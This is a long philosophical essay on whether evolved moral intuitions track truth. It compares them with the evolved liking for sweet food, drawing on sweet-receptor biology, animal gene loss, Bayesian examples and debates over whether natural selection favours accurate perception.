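# Whether ethical intuitions track truth or are only adaptive: the comparison with a taste for ice cream

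## The comparison with ice cream and the terms it needs

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that deals with what moral judgments are, whether any of them are true and how anyone could know it. One recurring argument in metaethics compares moral feelings with a liking for sweet food. Most people like ice cream. The usual explanation is that sugar and fat gave human ancestors energy they badly needed, so those who enjoyed such food ate more of it and left more descendants. Few people conclude from this that ice cream is good apart from anyone's enjoyment of it. Many moral feelings seem to have a similar history. Parents who felt bound to protect their children raised more of them, and people who resented cheats lost less to cheating. Perhaps, then, moral feelings were useful but are no evidence about what is really right or wrong.

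Set out in steps, the comparison runs as follows.

1. Natural selection explains why people like ice cream. A liking for sweet, fatty food was adaptive, meaning that it helped its bearers' ancestors survive and reproduce.
2. This explanation needs no fact that ice cream is good in itself. The ancestors would have gained just as much from the liking without one.
3. So the liking is no evidence that ice cream is good in itself.
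4. Natural selection explains moral feelings in the same way, and the explanation needs no moral facts.
5. So moral feelings are no evidence of moral facts.

The argument depends on a usually unstated principle that an impression is evidence for a fact only if the fact helps explain why people have the impression. When someone sees a table, the impression is a reason to believe the table is there because the table helps explain it. If the table played no part in the explanation, the impression would not be a reason to believe in it.

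Whether selection explains moral feelings is an empirical question. In *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, Isserow argues that the strength of any argument of this type depends on the evidence for its evolutionary hypothesis, and she finds that evidence weak.

Nearly everyone rejects the idea that ice cream is good in itself before hearing any biology, which is not true of objective morality. It is therefore hard to tell how much the biology contributes to the verdict about ice cream. *Why I Believe in Objective Tastiness*, a parody, copies a defence of objective morality line by line, replacing ethics with food. It includes the evolutionary objection that believing sugar is delicious would have been just as useful whether or not it really was. The parody works because readers already found objective tastiness absurd. In *Gastronomic Realism*, the philosopher Don Loeb (2003) treats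 the same parallel seriously. He argues that much of the reasoning philosophers use to defend objective moral facts applies about as well to objective facts about food, so the two views should be accepted or rejected together. He grants that this does not directly undermine the moral view.

### Versions of the comparison

The comparison has no single source, and people use it to make different points. The Chinese philosopher Mencius, who had no sceptical purpose, wrote some 2,300 years ago that moral principles please the mind as meat pleases the mouth. In the eighteenth century, David Hume went further, holding that morality is "entirely relative to the sentiment or mental taste of each particular being", as sweet and bitter are. Simon Blackburn, a later follower of Hume, used ice cream as his example. On his view, people describe the world as if it contained qualities matching their feelings,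 much as "the niceness of an ice cream answers to the pleasure it gives us". Philosophers call this view projectivism. It does not rest on the theory of natural selection, which was developed after Hume's death.

More recent writers bring in evolution. In a public talk, *Cute, sexy, sweet, funny*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009) argued that honey is sweet because we like it, whereas most people think we like it because it is sweet. He said that nobody could find the sweetness by studying glucose molecules, and that the explanation lies in brains that evolved to seek out sugar. He explained the cuteness of babies and the sexiness of bodies in the same way. Chocolate cake, he added, is a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object that sets off an evolved response more strongly than anything in the environment where the response evolved. Dennett does not discuss morality in the talk, so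 he supplies only the food half of the comparison. He also treats tasting sweet and being liked as the same thing, although someone who has had too much syrup can still taste that it is sweet without wanting more.

In his philosophy dissertation, *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth about Morality*, Joshua Greene (2002) applied the comparison to morality, using sexual attraction instead of food. A sexually receptive baboon looks very sexy to another baboon, and presumably the sexiness seems as much a part of the world as anything else. Humans, whose brains work differently, mostly fail to see it. Greene argues that baboons see each other as sexy because this saves them from having to work out that mating would be to their advantage, not because they detect an independent property. He argues that people likewise see an act as wrong, immediately and without effort, because such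 reactions helped their ancestors live together.

Greene also says that two people who disagree about whether someone is sexy can fully describe their disagreement by saying that one of them finds him sexy and the other doesn't. This isn't enough when people disagree about torturing animals, because each means that the act would be right or wrong whatever either of them felt. Talk of sexiness may therefore survive the evolutionary explanation, but Greene thinks ordinary moral talk turns out to be mistaken.

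In *A New Science of Morality, Part 1*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2010) used the comparison with taste to argue against philosophers who reduce morality to a single principle. He likened them to the owner of an imaginary restaurant that serves nothing but sweeteners. He proposed that the mind has a small set of moral "taste receptors" on which every culture builds its own morality, just as every culture builds its own cuisine on the tongue's five kinds of taste receptor. He pointed out that tastes and moral reactions both come with an immediate pull towards a thing or away from it, and that people already speak of acts that leave a bad taste in the mouth. Haidt did call morality "a consensual hallucination", but the analogy with receptors does not commit anyone to that view, because receptors on the tongue respond to something real.

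Opponents of objective morality have since listed the stock examples together: babies are cute to us, certain bodies are sexy to us, and honey is sweet to us, but none of them has these qualities objectively. Some add that selection explains both which acts people find wrong and why the wrongness seems objective to them. They argue that people who think a rule binds everyone cooperate more dependably than people who regard it as a preference.

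Other writers compare morality with a choice of flavour. *Why Insights in Evolutionary Moral Psychology Help Resolve Long-Standing Meta-Ethical Questions* (2017), a short essay, gives this as the standard picture of moral relativism, in which some people like vanilla, some like chocolate, and no objective norm ranks the flavours. Its author accepts a form of relativism but thinks this picture is too simple, because a preference for vanilla looks arbitrary, whereas moral intuitions have evolved functions. One person's moral intuitions also often conflict, and acts have consequences for other people that are often not known in advance. The point about arbitrariness does not affect the five steps above, because they concern the liking for sweet, fatty food that most people share, not the choice between vanilla and chocolate.

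Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of artificial intelligence, also use ice cream in an unrelated argument that selection or training can produce preferences that are hard to predict in advance. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sugary, fatty food led people to eat healthily until they invented foods like Oreos.

### False, unsupported, or no facts at all

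Discussions of the comparison often conflate three conclusions: that moral beliefs are false, that they are unsupported, and that there are no moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) lists doubts about moral knowledge, justified moral belief, moral truth, and moral facts or properties as separate positions. *Moral Skepticism* (2014), a chapter in a philosophical handbook, distinguishes sceptics who deny that moral beliefs are true from those who deny only that anyone is justified in holding them.

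An unsupported belief can be true. If a man believes there is ice cream in the freezer because he dreamt it, he has no good reason for his belief, but it may still be true. Likewise, promises could bind people even if their reasons for thinking so turn out to be worthless.

Calling a moral belief false is a further claim, and it sometimes depends on there being moral facts. Suppose natural selection has left people believing that a stranger's pain matters less than a cousin's. Someone who calls this belief false because she thinks all pain matters equally is making a moral claim of her own and relying on its truth.

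In *Moral scepticism*, Nelson (1998) distinguishes two ways of denying that there are any moral facts. Some sceptics hold that every moral judgment is false because it presupposes objective values that do not exist. J. L. Mackie, who defended this position in 1977, called it an error theory. Others hold that moral judgments express feelings or influence behaviour and do not aim to state truths, in which case they are no more false than a cry of "Yum!" over a bowl of ice cream.

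The five steps support only the conclusion that moral beliefs based on nothing but moral feeling are unsupported. Concluding that there are no moral facts takes a further premise, usually that we shouldn't posit facts we don't need to explain anything. The philosopher Tyler John relies on this premise in Clearer Thinking's *Trying to convince Spencer to be a utilitarian* (2025), a conversation with the podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg. John says that psychology can account for all our moral judgments, or will when it improves, without mentioning moral facts, so he sees no reason to add them. The comparison with ice cream does not come up in the conversation, so the premise can be used without it.

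Greene thinks the economy of the evolutionary account is not enough to rule out moral facts. He writes that people whose interest in morality is not mainly explanatory can rightly reply "So what?", because evolution and psychology alone do not settle whether anything is right or wrong. His own argument against moral facts is metaphysical. Such facts would require basic principles connecting ordinary features of an act, such as the pain it causes, with its wrongness, and he finds nothing that could make those principles true. He then uses evolution to explain why people believe in moral facts anyway. In *From neural 'is' to moral 'ought'*, Greene (2003) distinguishes sharply between what is and what ought to be, but holds that neuroscience can still give people reason to rethink ethics.

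In philosophy, an undercutting defeater is information that removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. Suppose a woman sips some orange juice and judges that it has gone bitter, then remembers that she has just brushed her teeth and that toothpaste makes any orange juice taste bitter. The juice may still be bitter, but her sip no longer gives her a reason to think so. Similarly, suppose a man feels sure that a neighbouring people's marriage customs are wrong, then learns that he feels this only because his schoolmates used to mock them. The customs may be wrong, but his feeling is no longer a reason to believe it.

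A debunking argument is an argument that a belief loses its support once we learn what caused it. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce have written the best-known evolutionary ones. People have long answered the moral sceptic by saying that they are surer of their basic moral intuitions than of any philosophical argument against them. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* reports that Joyce thinks this answer fails against an evolutionary debunker, who offers evidence about where those intuitions come from. Similarly, someone who learns that toothpaste made their juice taste bitter cannot defend the belief that the juice is bitter by saying how sure they are.

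### What "good in itself" and "moral fact" mean

Whether the comparison succeeds depends a good deal on what one means by a moral fact. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. Greene illustrates it with youngsters who set fire to a cat for fun. Most people think this is wrong and would still be wrong if the whole community came to approve of it. In the parody of objective tastiness, the equivalent claim is that boiling an expensive cut of beef until it turns grey is gross even if everyone approves.

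Realists disagree about what kind of facts moral facts are. Naturalists think they are the kind the sciences study, while non-naturalists think they are a further kind, which John compares to the truths of logic. If "good food" means nourishing food, laboratory tests can show whether ice cream is good. A non-naturalist about food would say that even a complete list of its nutrients and effects on the body would leave a question open. In ethics, a naturalist might hold that an act's being wrong is the same thing as its causing needless suffering, while a non-naturalist might hold that wrongness is something in addition to the suffering.

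The difference between naturalism and non-naturalism matters for the claim that selection explains moral feelings without moral facts. The claim is easy to make against a non-naturalist, since biologists explain cooperation without referring to a further realm of value. But it may assume what it is meant to prove when the opponent is a naturalist. Suppose wrongness consists in harm to others, and people came to condemn harm because it damaged the groups they lived in. Then the explanation does refer to wrongness, because it refers to harm.

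Philosophers call a property response-dependent if a thing has it because of how some beings respond to that thing. "Yummy" is the usual example from food. "Nourishing" is not response-dependent, since a meal can nourish someone who hates it. Among moral words, "shocking" plainly depends on people's responses, but philosophers disagree about "wrong". Some think "wrong" depends on them too, and that this does not undermine moral facts. Greene replies that if cruelty is wrong only from our point of view, it is not really wrong.

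Response-dependent properties can be real. Ice cream is yummy to most people, and anyone who denied this would be mistaken. People's liking for ice cream is also excellent evidence that it is yummy to them, however the liking evolved. The comparison therefore casts doubt only on beliefs about goodness in itself. Learning that moral feelings evolved threatens moral beliefs if wrongness is what the realist says it is, but not if wrongness resembles yumminess.

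An ethical intuition is a moral judgment or impression that seems true on its own, not because someone inferred it from something else. In a well-known case from Haidt's research, people hear about an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex, and most say at once that it was wrong. When asked why, they search for reasons, and often keep the judgment even though the reasons they find don't satisfy them. The judgment that honey tastes good is just as immediate. Haidt describes intuitions as rapid, automatic and effortless, which fits both examples, but not every intuition in the philosopher's sense is a gut reaction. It seems true on its own, without any appetite being involved, that if one dish is tastier than a second, and the second tastier than a third, then the first is tastier than the third. The same goes for the thought that if one outcome is morally better than a second, and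 the second better than a third, then the first is better than the third. An evolutionary explanation of cravings and disgust does not automatically extend to thoughts like these.

A way of forming beliefs is truth-tracking if it tends to produce a belief because the belief is true. Greene's example is telling men from women by their faces, which people do at a glance and usually get right. The ability was useful because it was accurate. For other abilities, we have to ask which truth they track. A sweet taste is a fairly good sign that food contains sugar, but it may be no sign that the food is good in itself. Anger at a hunter who eats from everyone's kill and never shares his own may be a good sign that he has broken an understanding with the others. Realists and their critics dispute whether it is also a sign that he has done wrong.

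## What the taste for sweetness detects

Physiologists can follow a sweet taste from the tongue to the brain in some detail, so it is possible to check what the taste is a sign of. There are four candidates:

1. The food contains sugar.
2. Eating it benefits the eater.
3. Eating it will be pleasant.
4. The food is good whoever eats it.

Tasting sweet, containing sugar and being good for the eater don't always go together. A diet cola tastes sweet but contains no sugar. Lemonade contains a lot of sugar, which helps a tired hiker but harms a diabetic whose blood sugar is already high. The comparison with ice cream implies only that a sweet taste is not evidence that a food is good regardless of who eats it.

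### From the tongue to wanting more

People have about 5,000 taste buds, each with roughly 100 cells. Some of these cells carry the sweet receptor, which consists of two joined proteins, TAS1R2 and TAS1R3. Several research groups identified the receptor in 2001, but nobody knew its exact shape until a team at Columbia University published *The structure of human sweetness* (2025). The team needed more than 150 preparations over three years to purify enough of the protein, according to *Scientists Map Tongue’s Sweet Sensor*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute.

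The part of TAS1R2 outside the cell has two lobes that close like a Venus flytrap. In *Structure and activation mechanism of human sweet taste receptor*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared the empty receptor with receptors holding the artificial sweetener sucralose or advantame. In the empty receptor, the lobes were open at an angle of 112 degrees. When a molecule of either sweetener sat in the cleft between them, the angle narrowed to as little as 103 degrees. A loop of TAS1R2 then pushed against TAS1R3, and the lower parts of the two proteins moved apart. Wang and colleagues think this separation activates the receptor. Consistent with that explanation, the receptor responded more weakly to sweetener when they altered the loop.

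Neither team imaged the receptor with sugar in it. Sucralose is a chlorinated version of sucrose, which is ordinary table sugar, so Wang and colleagues infer that sugars bind in much the same way. Advantame is chemically quite unlike sugar, since it derives from aspartame, whose core is a pair of linked amino acids. But it bonds to several of the same points in the cleft and closes the lobes just as far. Some sweet substances don't use this cleft. *Sweet and umami TAS1R receptors* describes binding sites elsewhere on the receptor, including one for a sweet-tasting protein called brazzein. So the receptor responds to sugar and to any other molecule that causes the same change of shape. Aspartame is about 200 times as sweet as sucrose, and sucralose about 600 times.

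*Sweet Taste Is Complex* (Von Molitor, Riedel and colleagues, 2021) describes the main chain of chemical steps that the active receptor sets off inside the cell. A protein attached to the receptor triggers the release of calcium from stores within the cell, the calcium opens a channel that lets in sodium, and the resulting change in voltage makes the cell release ATP, a chemical that stimulates a nerve. Bitter substances set off the same steps through their own receptors, which sit on different cells, so the brain must rely largely on which cells are active to tell sweet from bitter. It cannot tell sugar from aspartame through this pathway. Some evidence suggests that sugar also acts on taste cells by a second route, perhaps by entering them, but researchers have not settled how much this contributes.

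The nerve signal reaches brain circuits that produce liking and wanting. Babies don't have to learn this response. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reports that newborns suck and make pleased faces when they taste something sweet. Later, how strongly people like sweetness varies with hunger, mood, experience and genes.

Sugar has another effect after the animal swallows it. Mice without a working sweet receptor show no preference for artificial sweeteners, but they still prefer sugar, though less strongly than ordinary mice do, according to *Mechanisms and Functions of Sweet Reception in Oral and Extraoral Organs*. *Learning of food preferences* describes an experiment in which ordinary mice had 48 hours to choose between the sugar glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K. At first they drank similar amounts of each, but they learned to distinguish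 the two and by the end strongly preferred glucose.

*The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2022) traced much of this ability to cells in the lining of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. These cells connect to the vagus nerve, which runs from the gut to the brain. The researchers bred mice in which green light silenced the cells, and delivered the light through a flexible optical fibre threaded into the gut. Eight of these mice that had previously preferred sucrose to sucralose then chose between the two for an hour with the light on. Sucrose made up 58.9% of what they drank, compared with 90.8% for five control mice that received the same light. The eight mice drank as much in total as before, and their preference for sucrose returned once the light was off. The researchers conclude that the mice still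 preferred sugar but could no longer tell which bottle held it.

Even these gut cells respond to glucose entering through a particular transporter, not to sugar in general. Fructose, which is also a sugar, produced no response in the vagus nerve, but a synthetic look-alike of glucose that the body cannot use as fuel did. Other sensors seem to respond to something closer to usable energy. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, mice much preferred flavours paired with infusions of glucose to flavours paired with the look-alike. Glucose also raised dopamine in the brain's reward circuits when infused directly into the vein from the gut to the liver, while the look-alike did not. Surgically bypassing the duodenum did not change the mice's preference, so the duodenal cells cannot be the whole explanation.

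Most of this evidence comes from mice, although Buchanan and colleagues found that tissue grown from one human donor's duodenum released the relevant signalling chemical in response to sucrose but not sucralose. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that the rodent findings do not establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat. The role of the vagus nerve is also uncertain, since several studies found that animals still learned to prefer glucose after surgeons cut the nerve's branches below the diaphragm.

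### Animals that lost the taste, and birds that regained it

If selection preserved the taste because it led animals to sugar, animals that have no use for sugar should tend to lose it. Cats are the best-known example. In *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar*, Li, Li and colleagues (2005) compared the two sweet-receptor genes of cats with those of dogs, humans, mice and rats. The cat's gene for TAS1R3 looked normal and was active in its taste buds. Its gene for TAS1R2 lacked 247 DNA letters, which scrambled the code after the gap and created a premature signal to stop building the protein.

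The researchers then checked whether the broken gene was still active. They tested cat taste tissue with more than 70 DNA probes and found no trace of activity. An antibody to the gene's protein marked taste cells in rats but none in cats. Six more cats, a tiger and a cheetah all had the same deletion, and earlier tests had shown that none of these species prefers sweetened water to plain water. Cats can taste bitter and sour substances and amino acids, so the loss is specific to sweetness.

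Li and colleagues could not tell whether the gene broke before or after the ancestors of cats stopped eating plants. A meat diet may have made the taste useless, or losing the taste may have helped turn cats into strict meat-eaters. One family cannot settle this, but a pattern across many families is better evidence. According to Live Science's *Why Pooh Bear Loves Honey, But Tigger Doesn't*, Jiang and colleagues examined 12 other meat-eating mammals and found a broken sweet-receptor gene in seven, including sea lions, spotted hyenas and Asian otters. Policarpo, Baldwin and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity and evolution of the vertebrate chemoreceptor gene repertoire*, searched the genomes of 1,527 vertebrates. Among mammals, they counted 17 separate losses of the gene on meat-eating branches of the family tree, six on plant-eating branches and two on omnivorous ones. In a statistical test,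 meat-eaters were significantly more likely than plant-eaters to lose it.

The match between diet and taste is far from perfect. Of the 117 meat-eating mammals in the study by Policarpo and colleagues, 63 lack the gene and 54 still have it. *A Matter of Taste* notes that the Canadian otter and the ferret eat meat and have an intact gene. *Unexpected loss of TAS1R1–TAS1R3 umami taste receptor function in carnivorous Lyncodontini mustelids* offers one explanation for such mismatches, which is that a gene an animal no longer needs survives until a chance mutation breaks it and spreads, and this can take a very long time. The explanation is plausible, but it means that no single exception could refute the link with diet, so the case for the link rests on the overall pattern. Giant pandas fit that pattern. They belong to the same order as cats and dogs but live almost entirely on bamboo. *The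 Bamboo-Eating Giant Panda (Ailuropoda melanoleuca) Has a Sweet Tooth* tested them because a plant-eater ought to have kept the taste, and found that they have.

Birds have no gene for TAS1R2, yet hummingbirds live mainly on nectar. Baldwin, Toda and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds*, put taste receptors from several birds into laboratory cells and exposed them to sugars and amino acids. In chickens and in swifts, the hummingbirds' closest relatives, the savoury receptor responded to amino acids but not to sugar. In hummingbirds, the same receptor responded to sucrose, glucose and fructose. The researchers then moved parts of one of the hummingbird receptor's two proteins into the chicken version. Changing 19 of the chicken protein's amino acids was enough to make it respond to sucrose when paired with the other hummingbird protein.

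Baldwin and colleagues also found that captive hummingbirds stopped drinking plain water within three or four licks, about a quarter of a second, which is probably too fast for any signal from the gut. The birds drank as much erythritol, which activates their receptor but has no food value, as sucrose. They strongly preferred sucrose to aspartame, which tastes sweet to humans but does not activate the hummingbird receptor. So taste can mislead hummingbirds about food, as it can mislead us, though not always in the same cases.

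Cockburn, Ko and colleagues (2022), in *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off*, reconstructed the receptors of extinct ancestors and dated the change to at least 22 million years ago, after hummingbirds split from swifts. Songbirds acquired a sugar response separately, through changes to the same savoury receptor. Cockburn and colleagues also found that hummingbirds drink eagerly from strong solutions of some amino acids, and they suggest that sugar and these amino acids may taste the same to the birds. If so, the taste indicates that a liquid contains either sugar or these amino acids.

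In all these cases, sugar helps explain why animals have the taste. The taste tended to survive or evolve again where finding sugar mattered, and it often disappeared where it didn't. A sweet taste is therefore evidence of sugar by the comparison's own principle that an impression is evidence only of facts that help explain it.

### How good a sign of sugar it is

How strong the evidence is depends on what else tastes sweet. Bayes' theorem, a rule for working out how probable something is in the light of new evidence, makes this precise. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements. Suppose that 20% of the foods someone comes across are sugary, that 95% of sugary foods taste sweet, and that 5% of the others do too. The probability that a sweet food is sugary is then:

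(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.19 ÷ 0.23, or about 83%.

Out of 1,000 foods, 190 would be sugary and taste sweet, and 40 would taste sweet without being sugary.

Now suppose that manufacturers put artificial sweeteners into many foods, so that 40% of the foods without sugar taste sweet. The calculation becomes:

(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.19 ÷ 0.51, or about 37%.

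The person's tongue is the same in both cases, and it misses no more sugar in the second. Only the food supply has changed, so calling the taste reliable is incomplete without saying where. Even in the second case, a sweet taste is still some evidence of sugar, since it raises the probability from 20% to 37%. The absence of a sweet taste also remains a good sign that a food has no sugar, because the chance that such a food is sugary rises only from about 1.3% to about 2%.

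Measurements of real foods show a similar decline. *Taste of Modern Diets* compared how sweet foods taste with how much sugar they contain. Sugar content accounted for 51% of the variation in sweetness among unprocessed foods, 24% among processed foods and 18% among ultra-processed foods. These figures cannot replace the invented numbers in the example above, because they concern how sweet a food is and the example concerns only whether it is sweet at all. But they suggest that processing has weakened the link between sweetness and sugar.

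### Sugar that no longer helps

A liking for sweetness led human ancestors to energy-rich foods, and *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* lists fruit and honey among them. The sweet receptor is not very sensitive, and the Zuckerman Institute suggests that this steered people towards foods with a lot of sugar, since they would hardly taste a trace of it.

Sweetness was always an incomplete guide to which foods were worth eating. Nuts and meat contain more energy than most fruit but are not particularly sweet. In *Taste of Modern Diets*, sweetness had little overall connection with how much energy a food contained. The taste would have been more useful for narrower choices, such as picking ripe fruit over unripe. Bitterness similarly helps animals avoid poison, but according to the lecture notes *Bitterness and Food Rejection*, the two are not very strongly correlated, and plant-eating animals have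 to tolerate some bitterness to get enough to eat.

The benefit of eating sugar has changed more than the ability to detect it. Von Molitor and colleagues report that yearly sugar consumption rose from about 5 kilograms per person in 1800 to 70 kilograms in 2006, and that this has contributed to obesity, diabetes and heart disease. Unlike some amino acids and fats, sugar is not strictly necessary in the diet. A sweet taste may correctly indicate sugar and still lead someone who already has more than enough energy to eat food that harms them.

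One can regard ice cream, like the chocolate cake in Dennett's talk, as a supernormal stimulus. The biologist Niko Tinbergen made such stimuli famous through his studies of birds. An oystercatcher will try to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own. Its stronger attraction to larger eggs presumably evolved because it did no harm among real eggs. Nothing in the bird's environment was large enough to make the response go wrong.

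Honey contains far more sugar by weight than ice cream, but ice cream also contains fat, and few natural foods other than milk combine the two. Fat has its own signalling route from the gut to the brain, according to *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*, so ice cream stimulates two systems at once. The combined effect seems to be greater than the sum of the two. In *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, people of healthy weight offered to pay more for foods containing both fat and carbohydrate than the separate effects of each would predict, even after the researchers allowed for how much they liked each food. *Neurobiological Consequences of High-Fat High-Sugar Diets on the Mesocorticolimbic System*, a review, reports that sugar and fat together also release more dopamine than either does alone. None of these studies compared ice cream with the foods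 human ancestors ate, so calling ice cream a supernormal stimulus is a reasonable inference, not a measured result.

Ice cream and diet cola mislead people in different ways. Diet cola tastes as if it contains sugar when it does not, and the gut may eventually detect the difference. Ice cream does contain the sugar and fat that the tongue and gut detect, but a strong attraction to sugar and fat is no longer a good guide to what benefits the eater.

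### Pleasure, and goodness whoever eats it

A sweet taste is also some indication that a food will be pleasant to eat, but people vary in how much they enjoy sweetness. *Liking for Sweet Taste, Sweet Food Intakes, and Sugar Intakes* reports wide differences in liking among 179 people who were given seven foods of differing sweetness. The pleasure, unlike the sugar, doesn't exist until someone tastes the food. People can still be wrong about future pleasure, for example if they expect the tenth spoonful to be as enjoyable as the first. Whether the pleasure is itself valuable is a separate question.

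A chemist can test foods for sugar without tasting them and count how often sweetness and sugar occur together. Nobody has a comparable test for whether ice cream is good regardless of who eats it, so there are no such counts to use in the Bayes calculation. Under the comparison's assumption, however, the liking would have evolved with or without this kind of goodness. The liking is then equally probable either way, so it should not change anyone's opinion. Someone who thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance that ice cream was good regardless of who ate it should still think so after enjoying it.

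Evidence from other animals supports this assumption, because the taste follows what is useful to each species. A goodness that was the same for cats, hummingbirds and people would not help explain why only some of them have the taste. This doesn't prove that there is no such goodness, since an animal can lack a sense for something that exists, as cats do for sugar.

Even a taste for sweet food can be both adaptive and a guide to truth. The liking for sweetness was adaptive largely because sweetness was a reliable sign of sugar. To show that an evolved response is no evidence for a particular claim, one has to show that the response would have been just as useful if the claim were false. This is easy to show for the claim that ice cream is good regardless of who eats it. It is harder for moral feelings, which may have been useful because they detected something, such as whether other people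 could be relied on to cooperate.

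## When natural selection favours accurate beliefs

Many philosophers think that evolution supports trust in perception but not in moral judgment. An ancestor who failed to notice a cliff might walk off it. Similarly, Dogramaci (2022), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Our Reliability*, says our ancestors had to spot hungry crocodiles in the river and tell nutritious blueberries from poisonous redberries. Moral beliefs seem to work differently. Parents who believe they must protect their children will do so, and the children are just as safe if the belief is false.

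Dogramaci quotes several philosophers who accept this contrast, though he later rejects it. One of them, Sharon Street, argues that nearby things with causal powers can affect survival, so selection may well have made our beliefs about them accurate. Some psychologists doubt that selection made even these beliefs accurate.

### "Fitness beats truth"

The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues argue that selection favours perceptions that guide useful action, and that such perceptions usually don't match the world. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where two files can appear in the same folder but be stored in different parts of the disk.

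A frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools illustrates the idea. The eggs do badly if the water is too fresh or too salty. Suppose that pools fall into four equally common ranges of saltiness, and that laying in them produces 1, 5, 5 and 1 surviving offspring, from freshest to saltiest. Suppose also that the frog can distinguish only two kinds of pool and must choose between two pools drawn at random.

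One frog sees pools as "low" or "high" in salt. Low and high pools both produce 3 offspring on average, so seeing the difference doesn't help and the frog averages 3. Another frog sees pools as "middle" or "outer". Middle pools produce 5 offspring and outer pools produce 1. This frog finds at least one middle pool three times out of four, so it averages (3/4 × 5) + (1/4 × 1) = 4, and its descendants will replace the first frog's.

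Hoffman and his colleagues would count only the losing frog's perception as truthful, because it preserves the order of the amounts, with every low pool less salty than every high one. The winner groups the freshest pools with the saltiest. Its advantage depends on a payoff that rises and then falls as saltiness increases. If the four ranges, from least to most salty, produced 1, 3, 5 and 7 offspring, the low/high frog would average 5 and the middle/outer frog 4. Hoffman and his colleagues accept that truthful perception can win when the payoff keeps rising, but they think such cases are rare because too little or too much of most things is bad for animals.

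The winning frog still perceives something true, because a pool it sees as middle does have a middling amount of salt, and eggs do better there. A piece on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) raised this objection to Hoffman's simulations. The simulations are not evidence that selection favours inaccurate perception, because they show that accurate perception of payoffs beats accurate perception of resources in a game designed to make the two diverge.

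*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens, Hoffman and colleagues, turned the idea into a theorem. It compares two ways of using the same sensory signals. A "truth" animal works out which state of the world most probably caused a signal and acts as if that state were certain. A "fitness-only" animal averages the payoffs of every state that could have caused the signal, weighted by how probable each one is. In the paper's example, an animal chooses between two signals, A and B, each of which could come from any of three foods.

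| Food | Share of all food | Benefit of eating it | Chance of signal A | Chance of signal B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Second | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Third | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

By Bayes' theorem, signal A comes from the three foods with probabilities 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, so its average benefit is (20 + 36 + 9) ÷ 13 = 5. For signal B, the probabilities are 3/15, 3/15 and 9/15, and the average benefit is (60 + 12 + 27) ÷ 15 = 6.6. The truth animal takes A to be the second food, worth 4, and B to be the third, worth 3. It therefore chooses A and gets 5 on average, while the fitness-only animal chooses B and gets 6.6.

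The theorem gives a minimum chance that the fitness-only strategy drives out the truth strategy. If an animal has n possible perceptions, and the payoffs and probabilities could be anything, that minimum is (n − 3) ÷ (n − 1), which is 78% for ten perceptions and 98% for a hundred.

The proof counts possible pairs of choices as if the two animals' preferences were unrelated. This is reasonable if payoffs are scattered at random across the states of the world, but in nature similar things often have similar payoffs. Two figs of similar ripeness are usually worth about the same, so an animal that guesses the most likely degree of ripeness will seldom make a serious mistake. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor objected in 2014 that Hoffman had no good reason to assume so little connection between the structure of the world and the structure of payoffs.

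The fitness-only animal also needs information about the world, because to get its average of 6.6 right, it has to respond as if it knew how common each food is and how often each one causes signal B. The truth animal loses because it considers only the most likely possibility, so it uses accurate information poorly.

### One perception with many uses

The frog's choice depended on a single perception with a single use. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez argues that Hoffman's result holds only for animals in this position. Hoffman's own example is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with shiny brown beer bottles, responding to one cue with one action. Many animals combine several cues. Some bark beetles, for example, choose a tree by both its smell and the colour of its bark, and neither is enough alone.

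Martínez modelled a beetle of this kind. The best amount of the smell was low on dark trees and high on light ones, and the beetle learned the colour of the bark through a separate sense. The best perception of smell that preserved the order of the amounts had an average payoff of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.44 for the best one that did not. The order-preserving perception did better whenever the two best amounts were more than a modest distance apart.

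The frog example shows why. Suppose that in spring a frog has 5 offspring in either of the two fresher ranges and 1 in either of the two saltier ones, and that in autumn the numbers are reversed. A low/high frog that knows the season averages 4 offspring in both seasons. A middle/outer frog averages 3, because its two categories yield the same average number of offspring in either season.

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, tested a similar idea by simulating evolution. Their simulated animals saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as either red or green. An animal always saw a given amount as the same colour, but it knew which task it faced and could prefer red for one task and green for another. The researchers counted its perception as truthful if the red amounts were all larger or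 all smaller than the green ones. For each number of tasks, they ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations each.

A truthful perception was the most common type at the end of only 8% of the simulations with one task, 12% with five, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000. A few extra tasks made little difference in this model, whereas two contexts were enough in Martínez's, where the best values lay far apart. Berke and colleagues also assume that perception doesn't change with the perceiver's goals. They support this with visual illusions, which persist after people learn they are illusions, but acknowledge that the assumption is controversial.

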